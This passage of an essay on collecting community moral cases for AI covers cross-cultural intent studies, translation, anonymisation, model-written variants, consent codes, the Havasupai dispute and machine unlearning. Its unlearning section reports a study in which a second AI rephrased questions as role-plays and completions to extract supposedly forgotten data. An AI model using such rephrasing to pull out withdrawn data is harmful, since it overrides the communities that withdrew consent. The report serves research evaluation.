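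In a further experiment with 72 Yasawans, some first listed thoughts that God would or would not want them to have, and others listed actions. Those who listed thoughts then judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents, as North Americans do. A collector could therefore change which case enters the repository by what they discuss before the story, for example by asking the elder what he thinks was going through the young man's mind.

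The evidence from most of the other societies is thinner. Of the 322 people in the ten-society study, 66 were from Yasawa and an average of 28 were from each of the others. If the researchers divided the stories evenly, about 14 people in a typical society heard the poisoning story with a bad intention or a motive, and about 14 heard it without. That is very little evidence for a claim about what the Himba think of poisoning a well.

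Barrett himself now argues against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intentions. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, point out that in the 2016 data the importance of intent varied as much between kinds of wrong as between societies. They also note that societies disagreed even more about how serious each wrong was, but this is weaker support because it does not concern intentions.

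They offer another explanation for harsh judgements of the accidental poisoning. People who rely on scarce water may feel that putting anything into a shared supply is reckless, whatever the person believed. They also note that under American law, people must pay for some harms that nobody intended, without being considered wicked. The village's judgement about the goats may therefore be less unusual than it looks. A scale running from punishment to reward would not capture this kind of judgement in either country.

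Sperber would first ask which harms the people in a place judge differently when the harm is accidental, then design experiments to suit that place. He accepts that this makes societies harder to compare. His advice is easier to follow in a case repository than in a psychology study, because a repository does not need the same story from every community. The collector could let the elder tell the case in his own way and then ask what the goats were for. But the record would then depend heavily on how the collector understood the answer. Barrett warns that ethnographers' explanations tend to persist because other researchers have trouble testing them.

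### Translation

Barrett's team used back-translation, in which a translator puts the local version back into the original language so that the researchers can look for differences. The method catches many mistakes, but not those that don't show up in the back-translation. McNamara and colleagues cite research in a Mayan part of Mexico where people put mistakes and deliberate deceit in one category, which ethnographers call "deception". Suppose the young man had mistakenly told his neighbours that the powder was safe. If their language had a single word for this category, an accurate translator might write that he deceived them, and the back-translation would match the original, but an English reader would think he had lied.

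The word chosen for the goats could cause a similar problem. "Fine" would suggest that someone had convicted the young man, and "gift" would suggest that his relatives could have kept the animals. Hanna's example of the Tsilhqot'in travellers, whose gifts became a "toll" in English, shows how such a choice can change what people still owe one another.

Sometimes a translator has to replace part of the situation as well as the words. For the story about forbidden food, each ethnographer picked a food that they expected people in the society they studied to disapprove of eating. The Hadza version used snake meat, and the Hadza thought eating it was bad even by mistake. The Los Angeles version used dog meat, and Barrett was surprised to find that people there were more or less neutral about it. Although the two stories matched as written, only the Hadza version described something its listeners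 considered wrong.

A collector can check for this by asking listeners what they think happened. When McNamara and colleagues did so, Yasawans rated the accidents as neither deliberate nor accidental. The researchers also asked what other people would think of the wrongdoer. Indo-Fijians' answers were closer to Indigenous Fijians' judgements than to their own, perhaps because they took "other people" to mean Indigenous Fijians. Checks like these show that listeners have understood a story differently, but not how to fix the problem.

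The repository could also keep the elder's own word for the payment beside the English, with a note on what that word covers. That would help a careful human reader, but a language model that handles the elder's language badly would probably still rely on the English word.

### Removing identifying details

The details that identify people often decide a case. Barrett and Saxe quote a description of Igbo justice in which punishment and compensation after a killing depend on the relationships and histories of the people involved. In the village courts of the Enga, in Papua New Guinea, a wrongdoer's family and community usually help pay what he owes, but not if he is a repeat offender.

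If the young man in the well story had never caused trouble before, and his sister had married into one of the families that fell ill, an editor who wanted to protect him would probably remove both facts. The entry might then read, "A man accidentally contaminated a shared water source, and his family compensated those affected." This is true, but it looks like a rule that families always pay for accidents. It no longer shows whether his relatives would have paid if he had done it twice, or if the sick families had been strangers.

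The editor could instead remove the names and keep the relationships. This would hide a man's identity in a city, where thousands of men have a sister who married a neighbour. A settlement of 50 people might have eight young men, two of whom have a married sister there, and everyone would know which of the two had gone near the well. Outsiders would not recognise him, but his neighbours would, and their opinion of him matters most.

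Changing facts that don't affect the judgement would hide him better. The goats could become sheep, and the powder could become a liquid. But the editor would need someone from the village to say which facts those are, because goats might be the usual payment for illness and sheep the payment for an insult.

### Variants written by a language model

The Washington researchers had a model generate new cases from their seed cases by changing one fact at a time. In the well story, an obvious fact to change is whether the young man knew the powder was poisonous. A model might change only that fact, as with the gender switch in the loon story, so that a deliberate poisoner's relatives would hand over the same goats as in the original story.

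A community might handle accidental and deliberate versions of the same harm quite differently. Barrett and Saxe describe how people in Madagascar respond when someone breaks a neighbour's bucket. An apology and a replacement are enough if it was an accident, but if it was deliberate, the village holds an assembly and the offender pays extra as a penalty. So the person's intention affects who decides the matter as well as how much they pay.

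The best evidence on the mistakes that models introduce comes from India. Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, began by asking 24 people to mark whatever was wrong in stories that GPT-4 had written about their home regions. From the comments they drew up seven categories:

- cultural inaccuracies
- unlikely scenarios
- clichés
- oversimplifications
- factual errors
- errors of language
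- errors of logic

They then had six models write 540 stories in English and 13 Indian languages. Each of 108 native speakers from 71 places read five stories set in the place they knew best. The readers marked 2,925 errors, an average of 5.4 per story, and found at least one in 88% of the stories.

Some of the errors would matter in a moral case. One story called a *phuphaji* an aunt, although the word means the husband of one's father's sister. In another, a wedding guest wore an ornament that only the bride and groom wear. In a third, the heroine went to a temple to meet a priest called Father Thomas, although a priest with that title would be found in a church. A reader from Kolkata objected that a story used *rangoli*, a word known all over India, for the floor art that people in Kolkata call *alpana*.

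The 88% also includes misspellings and bad grammar, so it overstates how often the models got the culture wrong. Stories in English averaged 0.8 cultural inaccuracies. Stories in the languages with the least text had about four times as many errors as those in English, but most of the additional ones were language errors. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more error than stories set in the largest cities.

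| Model | Errors per story | Culture-specific details per story | Share of those details that were wrong | Correct answers to English questions on culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 46 | 8.6% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87 | 4.5% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 74 | 7.1% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 76 | 8.3% | 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62 | 10.9% | 72% |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 70 | 11.4% | 69% |

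A developer who chose a model by its error count would pick Llama, which made the fewest errors partly because it wrote the blandest stories. Gemini included almost twice as many local details as Llama and got a smaller share of them wrong. A moral case without local detail would be hard to fault, but it would be of little use as a precedent from a particular community.

The last column comes from a test of 1,683 questions that Bhagat and colleagues made from the errors. On average, the models answered 77% correctly in English and 60% in Indian languages. Even on English questions based on errors in its own stories, each model got at least 71% right. So the models often had the information but did not use it while writing. A developer who gave a model a fact sheet about the village could not be sure that the model's variants would follow it.

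Some of the distortion may come from the prompts. One was for a story about a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal desire. A model can set that story anywhere in the world, but the premise is that tradition and desire conflict, and nobody in the well story is torn between them.

These results are only a rough guide to synthetic cases. Each story had just one reader, who was looking for errors, so another reader might have marked fewer. The models also started with little more than a topic and a place, whereas a variant starts with a real case, so the model has less to invent. But Telugu and Marathi were among the languages with the least text in the study, and they have tens of millions of speakers, so a model would probably make more mistakes about a people of 2,000.

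People from the village could check every variant. The Indian readers were paid for two hours to read five stories of about 1,000 words each. The 33 seed cases could produce 495 variants, which would take one person 198 hours to check at that pace. Variants might be much shorter than these stories, but checking them all would still be a lot to ask of a small settlement. A developer could also make no variants and accept a repository with far fewer precedents.

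### Indigenous characters made with AI

Public arguments over AI-generated Indigenous content have mainly been about pictures and videos, but written moral cases could go wrong in similar ways. Kasosi (2025), in *Indigenous Peoples and AI*, describes a 2024 campaign in which Kenya's State Department of Culture used AI-generated images to represent the Maasai. Kasosi, who is Maasai, saw men in the images wearing a neck ornament that belongs to women and signifies their role and status. A language model could make the same mistake in a story by changing a character from a woman to a man without changing the character's clothes.

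"Jarren", an AI-generated character who looks like an Aboriginal Australian man, presents wildlife videos on social media pages called Bush Legend. NITV's *No Mob, No Country* (2026) reports that the pages had almost 200,000 followers, many of whom thought he was real. He has no family and belongs to no Aboriginal nation. His creator, Keagan Mason, is a non-Indigenous man living in New Zealand.

In Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind ‘digital blackface’ controversy revealed as living in NZ* (2026), Mason says that the project is about wildlife and does not speak for any cultural group, and that he has always labelled the videos as digitally created. The head of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that builds its own language technology, replied that content from someone pretending to be Indigenous is not authentic, even if it contains some facts.

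Labels evidently did not stop people from believing Jarren was real. If a similar character started giving advice about family quarrels, a collector searching the web for Aboriginal moral cases could mistake its opinions for those of an Aboriginal man. A model trained on the collected cases would then learn about Aboriginal people from text that another model made up.

A repository can guard against this by recording who told each case and refusing any case it cannot trace to a person. It should also mark its own synthetic cases. But it cannot control what happens when someone copies a case without its label.

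### Judgement by a crowd

A repository could try to be fair by drawing its judges from the whole world in proportion to population. With about 8.3 billion people in the world, a sample of 1,000 would contain on average this many speakers of a language with 2,000 speakers:

$$1{,}000\times\frac{2{,}000}{8{,}300{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00024$$

Only about one such sample in 4,000 would include a single speaker. The repository would need more than 4 million judges to expect one speaker among them. Real crowd-work platforms would do worse, since they reach few places like the village with the well.

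Suppose the repository notices this and adds ten speakers of the language. All ten approve of a reply that tells the young man's relatives to compensate the sick families. Of the other 1,000 judges, 300 approve and 700 disapprove because they think an honest mistake leaves nobody owing anything. Adding the ten speakers changes the vote against the reply only from 700–300 to 700–310.

Ten votes can change a majority only if the other votes are almost evenly divided. Here they would decide the result only if between 496 and 500 of the other 1,000 judges agreed with them. If all 1,000 disagreed, it would take 1,001 speakers to outvote them, which is more than half of everyone who speaks the language. Ten ratings also barely change an average. If 1,000 people rate a reply 4 out of 5 and ten rate it 1, the average falls from 4.00 to 3.97.

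The crowd in this example has not misunderstood anything. According to Barrett and Saxe, people in Los Angeles treated a reasonable mistake as almost a complete excuse, and they are entitled to that opinion. The case is distorted when their opinion is used to settle what happened in someone else's village.

A repository could have a panel for each community and store each panel's judgement separately, under the community's name. That would make more sense than giving each of the ten speakers 100 votes to make them equal to the rest of the crowd, because one person's bad mood would then count 100 times.

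Small panels give uncertain answers. If seven members out of ten approve of a reply, the true level of approval in the community could plausibly be from about 40% to 89%, even if the repository picked the ten at random. The repository could reduce the uncertainty by recording the disagreement and the reasons on each side, although a system that needs one precedent would still have to choose between them.

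### Retrieval and the "Indigenous view"

A typical retrieval program converts each stored case into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the program converts the question in the same way, finds the cases with the closest numbers, and adds those cases to the model's instructions. The match depends mostly on subject matter, so a question about dirty water tends to bring up cases about dirty water, wherever they come from.

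A woman in northern Canada might tell a chatbot that she is Indigenous and ask what her brother should do after accidentally spilling fuel into a shared water tank. If the repository had no cases from her people, the closest match would be the well story, which is labelled "Indigenous". The chatbot would then tell her that in Indigenous communities the whole family owes compensation, whatever the person intended, and so attribute one village's judgement to hundreds of millions of people.

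Image generators already make this kind of generalisation. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) reports that adding the word "Indigenous" to a prompt led the generators to show people in "traditional" headgear and dress, whatever they were doing. When prompts asked for caps, the generators showed Americans in caps but still showed Indigenous people in feathers. A text model might generalise less, but these images show how strongly one broad label can influence an AI system's output.

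Indigenous societies do not share a single view of accidents that a chatbot could report. The small-scale societies in Barrett and colleagues' study differed in how much intent mattered and in which excuses they accepted. Barrett and Saxe also discuss a survey of old ethnographies that had enough information on 38 societies. In 16 of them, people faced the same punishment or owed the same compensation whether or not they had meant any harm, though usually only for killings.

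A case collected from members of a community can still mislead if it is used to judge other kinds of wrongdoing. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe on the community even if the couple did not know they were related. Everyone then has to help repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch also found that people understood the role of intention well, both in incest and in other kinds of wrongdoing. If an incest case were the only Malagasy case in a repository, a chatbot using it might treat intentions as irrelevant to Malagasy people and give bad advice about a bucket broken by accident.

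Developers could label each case with a particular people and place, the date, and the kind of wrong it involves. The system could then tell the woman that it had no cases from her people, and describe how a village elsewhere had once handled something similar. That would be honest, and she could decide whether the comparison was useful. But most speakers of small languages would get the same message for years, because the repository would have nothing from their people.

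People from the communities could also test the system's answers. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes designing tools for auditing AI with educators in Hawai'i. It notes that many Indigenous researchers doubt AI can respect cultural nuance, which makes such audits harder to organise. Auditors are also likely to ask mostly about their own community. People from the village with the well could correct a bad answer about their customs, but they would probably never see the answer the woman in Canada received.

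## Who can speak and consent for a community?

The elder who told the well story can sign a consent form for himself. But his story also describes what the young man did, which families fell ill and what the relatives paid, and it reveals a rule the whole village lives by. If a company sold an assistant that told users families there pay for one another's mistakes, a moneylender could quote that claim to people who had never heard of the company.

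The company could also ask the young man, his relatives and the sick families for consent. That would solve most of the privacy problem, but the rule about payment also binds people who do not appear in the story. A man who explains why he gave up gambling reveals much less about anyone else, so his consent alone may be enough.

When a story reveals shared norms, it makes sense to ask the community as well as the storyteller, but whoever answers for the community may have their own reasons to block the story. Suppose a woman wants to describe how her village dealt with her violent husband, and the men who told her to go back to him now sit on the village council. If the company needs the council's consent, these men can keep her story out of the repository.

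### Consent under the AIATSIS code

In Australia, the code of ethics from AIATSIS (2020), the national institute for Indigenous studies, calls for both kinds of consent. A people or group must agree to any research that involves its collective rights, interests or knowledge, and researchers must still respect each participant's right to decide. A story like the one about the well would almost certainly need the group's agreement. AIATSIS intends the code for companies as well as universities. But it is compulsory mainly for projects funded by AIATSIS or two government research councils, so a company that paid for its own collection could probably ignore it.

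Consent has to be free, prior and informed, and AIATSIS (2020) explains in a separate guide how to obtain it. If the well were in an Aboriginal community, the company would have to do roughly the following:

1. Find out whether the community has its own rules for researchers.
2. Approach a representative organisation, such as a land council, or the elders. Some elders' councils are hard to reach without an introduction.
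3. Ask which families or groups the organisation does not represent, and hold separate meetings for them if necessary, for example by age or gender.
4. Give people clear information before any meeting, and enough time to discuss it with their families.
5. Negotiate an agreement that covers ownership, disputes and what happens if someone withdraws.
6. Get approval from an ethics committee that has Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander members.
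7. Ask each contributor, in the language they prefer, and make sure they know they can say no.

The community can reject the project or ask for changes. Even if it agrees, the elder can decline to tell the story, so the recording requires consent from both. People can consent aloud, which helps where few people write.

The third step gives women, young people and smaller families their best chance to be heard, but it relies on an organisation to tell the company whom it fails to represent, and the organisation may not want to name its critics. AIATSIS also leaves disagreements to whatever steps the parties write into their agreement. If the council said yes and the women's meeting said no, the outcome would depend on those steps.

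Bird finds that a PhD done this way with remote Indigenous communities takes at least a year longer than one done in an office, and costs a lot more.

### The San code and its gatekeepers

In March 2017 the leaders of three San groups in South Africa issued a code for researchers. They represented around 8,000 people, according to The Scientist's *San People Write Ethical Code for Research*. Down To Earth's *The San people of southern Africa* reports that about 130,000 San live in five countries of the region, so the leaders represented about one San person in 16.

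The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) explains why the San wanted a code. Genetics researchers had avoided San leaders, and researchers had photographed people in their homes, including breastfeeding mothers, without regard for San customs. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who contributed to the code before his death in 2016, asked researchers to come through the door and not the window.

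He used the door to mean the San's own procedures, which the South African San Council manages. Researchers must approach the San before they start, design the project with them, get it approved and stay in contact until publication. They should not assume that they will get approval. If researchers break the code, the San can refuse to work with their whole institution, and in extreme cases may publish the researchers' names in a "black book". A company that bypassed these procedures to collect one story could therefore lose access to everyone else in the community.

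The council cannot approve work outside South Africa, according to *Africa* by TRUST, a research ethics partnership that helped create the code. Namibia and Botswana have their own San councils, and TRUST (2019) covers their development in a history of San institutions. If a quarrel divided a family living on both sides of a border, a collector might need two approvals for one case.

Some researchers have struggled to get permission through a community's official channels. *The limitations of research codes and contracts* (Koot, Grant and colleagues, 2023), which has several San co-authors, describes the experiences of a group of ethnographers. In 2019 one researcher wanted to work with the ǂKhomani San in the Northern Cape. She could not reach the council from abroad, so she travelled there and eventually got a meeting. The council asked for a payment and wanted to approve every person she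 interviewed. It also told her not to meet "uneducated" members of the community, because they would not give her the "right" information. She waited four more weeks for a decision and then gave up.

Several ǂKhomani told one researcher they would gladly talk if she had a letter from the council, but feared punishment if she did not. Others had no interest in the council or did not know what it did. The council is based in Upington, 200 km away, and many residents did not remember taking part in its elections. One family turned down a different researcher because he had a contract with the council, which they felt did not represent them. They agreed to take part once they could write their own contract.

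These accounts come from people who wanted access, and the council might describe the same meetings differently. It had good reason to be strict, given how researchers had treated the San. Koot and colleagues support the aims of the codes and mainly want individuals to have more say in how the codes work. Still, pre-approval of contributors would be especially harmful in a case repository. If the council chose everyone who gave a judgement, an AI system would present the opinions of the council's preferred members as those of the San.

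### *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*

Dissent can be just as difficult for a people with well-established institutions. Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico has existed for over 600 years and has a governor, a council and a written constitution. In 1939 its council passed a rule that gave membership to the children of men who married outside the Pueblo, but not to the children of women who did. The rule resembles the Canadian law that affected Kahnawake, except that the Pueblo made it itself.

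Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo, married a Navajo man in 1941, and their children grew up in the Pueblo. A trial court found that her daughter Audrey and others in her position spoke Tewa, the Pueblo's language, and were culturally Santa Claran for all practical purposes. As adults, Martinez's children could not vote in tribal elections or inherit her home, and they would have no right to stay on the reservation after she died.

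Martinez failed to persuade the Pueblo to change the rule. She and Audrey then sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribal governments to deny anyone the equal protection of their laws. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to one. The majority held that Congress had not authorised such suits in federal court, which left the complaint to the Pueblo's own institutions without deciding whether the rule was fair.

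The majority argued that an outside court would weaken a tribe's authority, and that poor tribes could not afford to defend lawsuits far from home. It added that many disputes would depend on customs that tribal institutions understood better. The trial judge had gone further, reasoning that the people of Santa Clara knew which values mattered and had to live with the decision. He wrote that overruling them would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it".

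Justice White dissented, arguing for individual rights. Congress had passed the law to protect individuals from unjust acts by tribal governments, and he thought a right was of little use if nobody could enforce it. He objected to leaving enforcement to the authorities accused of breaking the law, particularly in Santa Clara, where the same council made the rules and judged complaints about them. Under the pueblo's constitution, the council hears the parties, withdraws to a private place and decides by majority vote (Santa Clara Pueblo, 2021). White also denied that a federal court would be taking over, since it would check only whether the tribe had violated a right listed in the law.

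Political philosophers call people in Martinez's position minorities within minorities. Will Kymlicka defends measures that protect a group from outsiders but criticises those that restrict its own members, though he is reluctant to let outsiders force a self-governing people to change. Chandran Kukathas would give groups more freedom, provided members can leave. Susan Moller Okin worried that group rights would strengthen the men already in charge, and wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in negotiating those rights.

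The freedom to leave a community has limited value. Under Santa Clara Pueblo's membership law, *Title IV* (2025), people who renounce their membership have 30 days to leave their homes on Pueblo land and can never rejoin. The freedom to leave didn't help Audrey Martinez, because she wanted to be admitted.

Kymlicka's distinction between protecting a group from outsiders and restricting its own members is useful for a company collecting cases. If a council refuses to let the company record anyone, it is protecting its people, and the company should accept this. If the council allows recordings only of men, a company that agreed would be helping it to restrict women. A court has to rule against someone, but a company can decline to collect anything on those terms. The women would still go unheard in the repository, but at least the company would not be presenting the men's judgements as everyone's.

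Members of the Pueblo voted overwhelmingly for a new policy in 2012, as *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reports, and the council repealed the old rule in December 2014. Children born since then can become members through either parent if a majority of the council approves. Those born earlier can also apply, but they are asked on the form whether they have ever disobeyed the council. The council need not give reasons for its decision, and no court can review it.

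Supporters of self-government can rightly say that the people of Santa Clara corrected the rule themselves, and supporters of individual rights can rightly reply that this took 36 years after the judgment. A case repository could have made the wait worse. If a company had asked the council in 1978 whether Audrey should inherit her mother's house and recorded the answer as "the Santa Clara view", the entry would have left out the Martinez family's opinion, and by 2015 it would have rested on a repealed rule.

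### Communities without a governing body

Some peoples have institutions that their state does not recognise. AIATSIS tells researchers that every part of Australia has people who speak for it, whether or not the law acknowledges their rights to the land. A company could apply the same principle elsewhere by asking people where they take their disputes, instead of asking a ministry for a list of representatives. If the government is hostile, however, an organiser who met a foreign company might get into trouble, and the only body that could safely sign might be one the government controls. Its signature would not be free consent, and the company should probably stay away.

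A company would also have to decide whether people who have moved away belong to the community it is asking. At the time of the lawsuit, Santa Clara Pueblo had about 1,200 members on the reservation and 150 elsewhere, and 150 to 200 non-members also lived on the reservation. A meeting of residents could have included Audrey Martinez but not the members who lived elsewhere, while a vote of members would have included them and excluded her.

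It would make sense for the choice of who consents to depend on the case. If a story about a village's well gets out, the people who live there are the ones affected, but a story about sending money home from a city concerns those who send it as much as those who receive it. AIATSIS accepts that a community can be regional, national or online. When a project has no clear community, it suggests that support could come from an Indigenous organisation or an advisory committee. Such a committee can give good advice, but the people concerned may not have chosen it to consent for them.

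No council can consent on behalf of everyone who speaks a very large language such as Igbo, which has more than 34 million speakers, and it is not obvious that one should. An Igbo writer who describes a quarrel over school fees reveals little about any particular speaker. Giving every speaker a veto would not work either, because even if only one in a million objected, at least 34 people could block the story.

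For such languages, collective consent makes more sense on a smaller scale. The family in the quarrel could decide whether to share its private details, and the village could do the same for a custom that outsiders would trace to it. A panel of Igbo speakers could check translations and warn the company about harmful stereotypes, without claiming to consent for all Igbo speakers.

### Three ways to organise consent

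Suppose a young nurse in the capital has saved enough to pay for her brother's last year of school. Their grandmother dies in the village, and the family asks the nurse to pay for a three-day funeral. She cannot afford both. She pays for the funeral, and her brother misses the year.

The company asks 12 elders and 20 younger adults what she should have done. Ten of the elders say she was right, because a funeral cannot wait and the mourners will help the family in its turn. Fifteen of the younger people think she should have paid the fees and held a small funeral. Across both groups, 17 people favour paying the fees and 15 support what she did.

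| Who consents | What happens to the nurse's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A governing body | The council of elders approves the case with its own judgement, or refuses it | Younger people may disappear from the record |
| Several bodies at different levels | The family decides about private details, the village about the funeral custom, and the people's council about AI use in general | The process is slow, and one body can block the others |
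| Contributors, with a community veto | The nurse and her family offer the case, and the community can stop it | The veto can silence people, and the company may treat silence as approval |

A governing body is the easiest for a company to deal with, since it provides one decision and one signature. It can also make a 17–15 disagreement look like unanimous support for the funeral. This doesn't require dishonesty, because if the council normally settles such questions, its members may sincerely regard their answer as the community's.

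The village could hold separate meetings for women and for young people before it decided. Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes, a young Māori author on AI governance, told Te Ao Māori News that young people need a seat where their people make decisions about AI, with support from their iwi. But each extra body that must approve a case makes a refusal more likely. If four bodies each approved 80% of cases, independently of one another, about 41% of cases would get through all four.

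The third arrangement lets people decide whether to offer their own stories, and the ǂKhomani family who wrote their own contract might prefer it. The community should be able to veto a case but not rewrite it. The company must also wait for an actual answer. If it took silence as consent after 90 days, every case sent to a council that did not answer its emails would be approved without prior consent. Even with these limits, the men on the village council could veto the story about the violent husband.

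Any power to protect a community's norms from outsiders is also a power over members who want to talk about them, and no arrangement removes that conflict. For a people with working institutions, the best compromise is probably to divide responsibilities clearly among several bodies and give each contributor the right to refuse. A settlement of 50 people may need only one open meeting and some private conversations. For Igbo, contributors could decide whether to share a case, and the family and village concerned could have a veto.

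### One judgement or both

If the community agrees to share the nurse's case, the repository should normally record both judgements. A chatbot given only the elders' view might tell another young woman that her people expect her to pay for a funeral, when many people her age would disagree. If the chatbot followed the majority view instead, it would tell her to pay the school fees, and she might be surprised to find when she went home that the elders expected her to pay for the funeral.

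A serious objection to recording both opinions is that, in a community where elders settle such matters, listing the two side by side would make them look equal and misdescribe how people there decide. Law reports deal with the same problem by printing dissents after the majority opinion, as with Justice White's in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, and lawyers don't mistake them for the ruling. The nurse's entry could likewise record who had authority to decide, what happened, who disagreed and why. It would also need a date, because the younger people may be elders in 30 years and may have changed their minds by then.

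One judgement would be enough if the two groups had discussed the case and agreed. Recording only one may also be necessary if including the disagreement would put someone at risk. In a small settlement, neighbours could work out who had criticised the elders. The dissenters should decide whether their view is included. If they keep it out, the company should attribute the remaining judgement to the council of elders, not to the community.

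## Can a community keep control after its cases are collected?

Suppose the nurse's family and village agree to share her case, with both judgements in it, and five years later they want it back. By then the company may have passed copies to other firms, generated variants of the case and trained a model on it. How much the village can recover depends partly on the agreement, but more on what the company has done with the case.

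### The Havasupai blood samples

The best-known dispute over secondary use concerns blood samples from the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon. In 1989, members of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was becoming more common among them. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* reports that Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, and that about 400 people gave blood between 1990 and 1994. (Other accounts put the number closer to 200.) The tribal council had authorised a study of diabetes, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, but the consent form allowed the samples to be used more broadly, to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders".

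The researchers did not find the genetic link they were looking for. They and others then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* reports that the university's ethics board had approved research on schizophrenia as well as diabetes, but participants said nobody had made this clear to them. Mental illness carried a heavy stigma in the tribe, and members said they would have refused. Carletta Tilousi, who had given blood, found out about the other studies only in 2003, at a dissertation presentation.

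The tribe sued in 2004. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008) records that the trial court ruled against the plaintiffs because it thought they had not given the state proper notice of their claims. A divided appeals court revived the case, according to *Arizona Tribe’s Suit Over Research Revived* in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. The two sides settled in 2010. The settlement included money for the tribe, funds for a clinic and a school, and the return of the DNA samples, according to a timeline from the NIH, the US government's medical research agency. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the form had given the researchers permission.

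An AI company could write an equally broad form. The elder who told the well story might sign one allowing "research and the improvement of our services", thinking of a recording for the school, and the company's lawyers could later argue that it covered training a model. Kirikowhai Mikaere of Te Kāhui Raraunga, the Māori data organisation, says in RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) that people have provided data without really giving permission for its use in AI. Collectors should therefore name the uses that permission to record covers, and ask separately for permission to train a model.

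Removing the elder's name would not solve this. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that US rules on human research do not cover de-identified samples or data. But a study can still stigmatise a group whose name stays on the data, and people may feel betrayed by a use they never agreed to. Drabiak-Syed (2016), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, argues that research practice should treat harms to a group, its culture and its dignity as legitimate risks.

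The Havasupai had advantages that a village in a dispute with an AI company might lack. They knew which university had taken the blood, and the university could return the samples because they were physical objects. Even so, they learned of the problem by luck, and the litigation took about six years.

### Deleting a case from a store and from a model

A company can keep the well story in a database for its system to retrieve, or it can train a model on the story. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

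The company can delete a stored case, but Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that summaries, search indexes and temporary copies may remain. A careful engineer can find and delete these too, but chat logs are easier to overlook. If the assistant has quoted the well story to users and the company trains its next model on those conversations, the deleted story will be in the new model's training data.

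Once a model has been trained on a community's story, nobody can cleanly find and delete that story from the model's parameters (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 2024). The reliable way to remove it is to take it out of the training data and train a new model. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), training a large model once can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so no company is likely to do this for one story. A company could more reasonably promise to leave the story out of the next model it trains, but the old model would stay in use until then.

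Retraining a model without a community's cases also doesn't guarantee that it will stop giving similar answers. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model that could still draw something like Spiderman after its developers had removed every copyrighted picture of him from its training data. Similarly, a model that had never seen the well story might still say that relatives should pay for an accident, because it had learned something similar elsewhere. The village could not tell from the answer whether the company had kept its promise.

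Researchers in machine unlearning have looked for ways to make a model forget using less computing power. Many of these methods train the model a little further to make it less likely to give the unwanted answers, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested four such methods on a small Llama model. They first trained it on questions and answers about roughly 200 invented authors, then used each method to remove two of the authors, who accounted for 40 of the questions and answers. On ordinary tests, several of the methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 for resembling a model that had never been trained on those two authors.

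They then attacked the models using a second AI model, which rewrote each question in eight ways, for example as a role-play or a sentence to complete, and tried again when it failed. The attacks recovered forgotten information in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model.

Those percentages may be too high. A response counted as a leak if an AI judge scored it above 0.2 on a scale of how much it revealed, and when people checked ten of the judge's decisions, they agreed with seven. Plain questions in seven other languages recovered very little (2.95%). But the gap between the ordinary tests and the attacks is so large that a more accurate judge would probably not close it. An ordinary test alone is therefore weak evidence that a company has removed a community's case.

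The invented authors were also an easier test, because the researchers knew exactly which 40 answers the model should forget. A moral case about a well may influence answers that never mention one. The company could add a filter that stops the assistant from retelling the story, but Xu, Du and colleagues distinguish this from removing the story's influence. A filter might be enough for a family that wants privacy, but it would not satisfy a village that no longer wants its judgement to contribute to a commercial product.

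A better technical option is to plan for withdrawal before training. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, describes a method called SISA, which divides the training data into separate parts, trains a smaller model on each and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. If someone withdraws an item, the developer retrains only the models trained on it. Voting works better for sorting pictures than for writing paragraphs. For a chatbot, a company could instead put each community's cases into its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that works alongside the main model. The company could then carry out a withdrawal by deleting the adapter, provided it had not also used the cases, or the adapter's answers, to train anything else.

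### One withdrawn case and its 15 variants

A company following the Washington process could turn the earlier story of the borrowed net into fifteen new variants by picking five dimensions and asking a language model for three variants on each, with everything else unchanged.

| Dimension | Seed case | Three variants |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned the net | A cousin | A brother, a neighbour, a stranger |
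| What the man borrowed | A net | A boat, a spear, an outboard motor |
| How much he caught | A large catch | A few fish, one fish, nothing |
| Who got the best share | His wife's parents | His children, a trader, an elder |
| How the owner complained | In front of everybody | In private, through an aunt, not at all |

This produces 15 synthetic cases. If the community withdrew the story and the company deleted only the seed case, anyone could rebuild it from the synthetic ones. For example, three variants change the owner of the net, but in the other 12 the owner is still a cousin. The same is true of every dimension, so the most common detail in each row is the original one.

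The company may have to delete more than just the variants. If ten crowd workers each rated five replies to each of the 16 cases on three scales, they would have produced 2,400 ratings. If the model wrote variants of each variant in the same way, it would produce another 225 cases.

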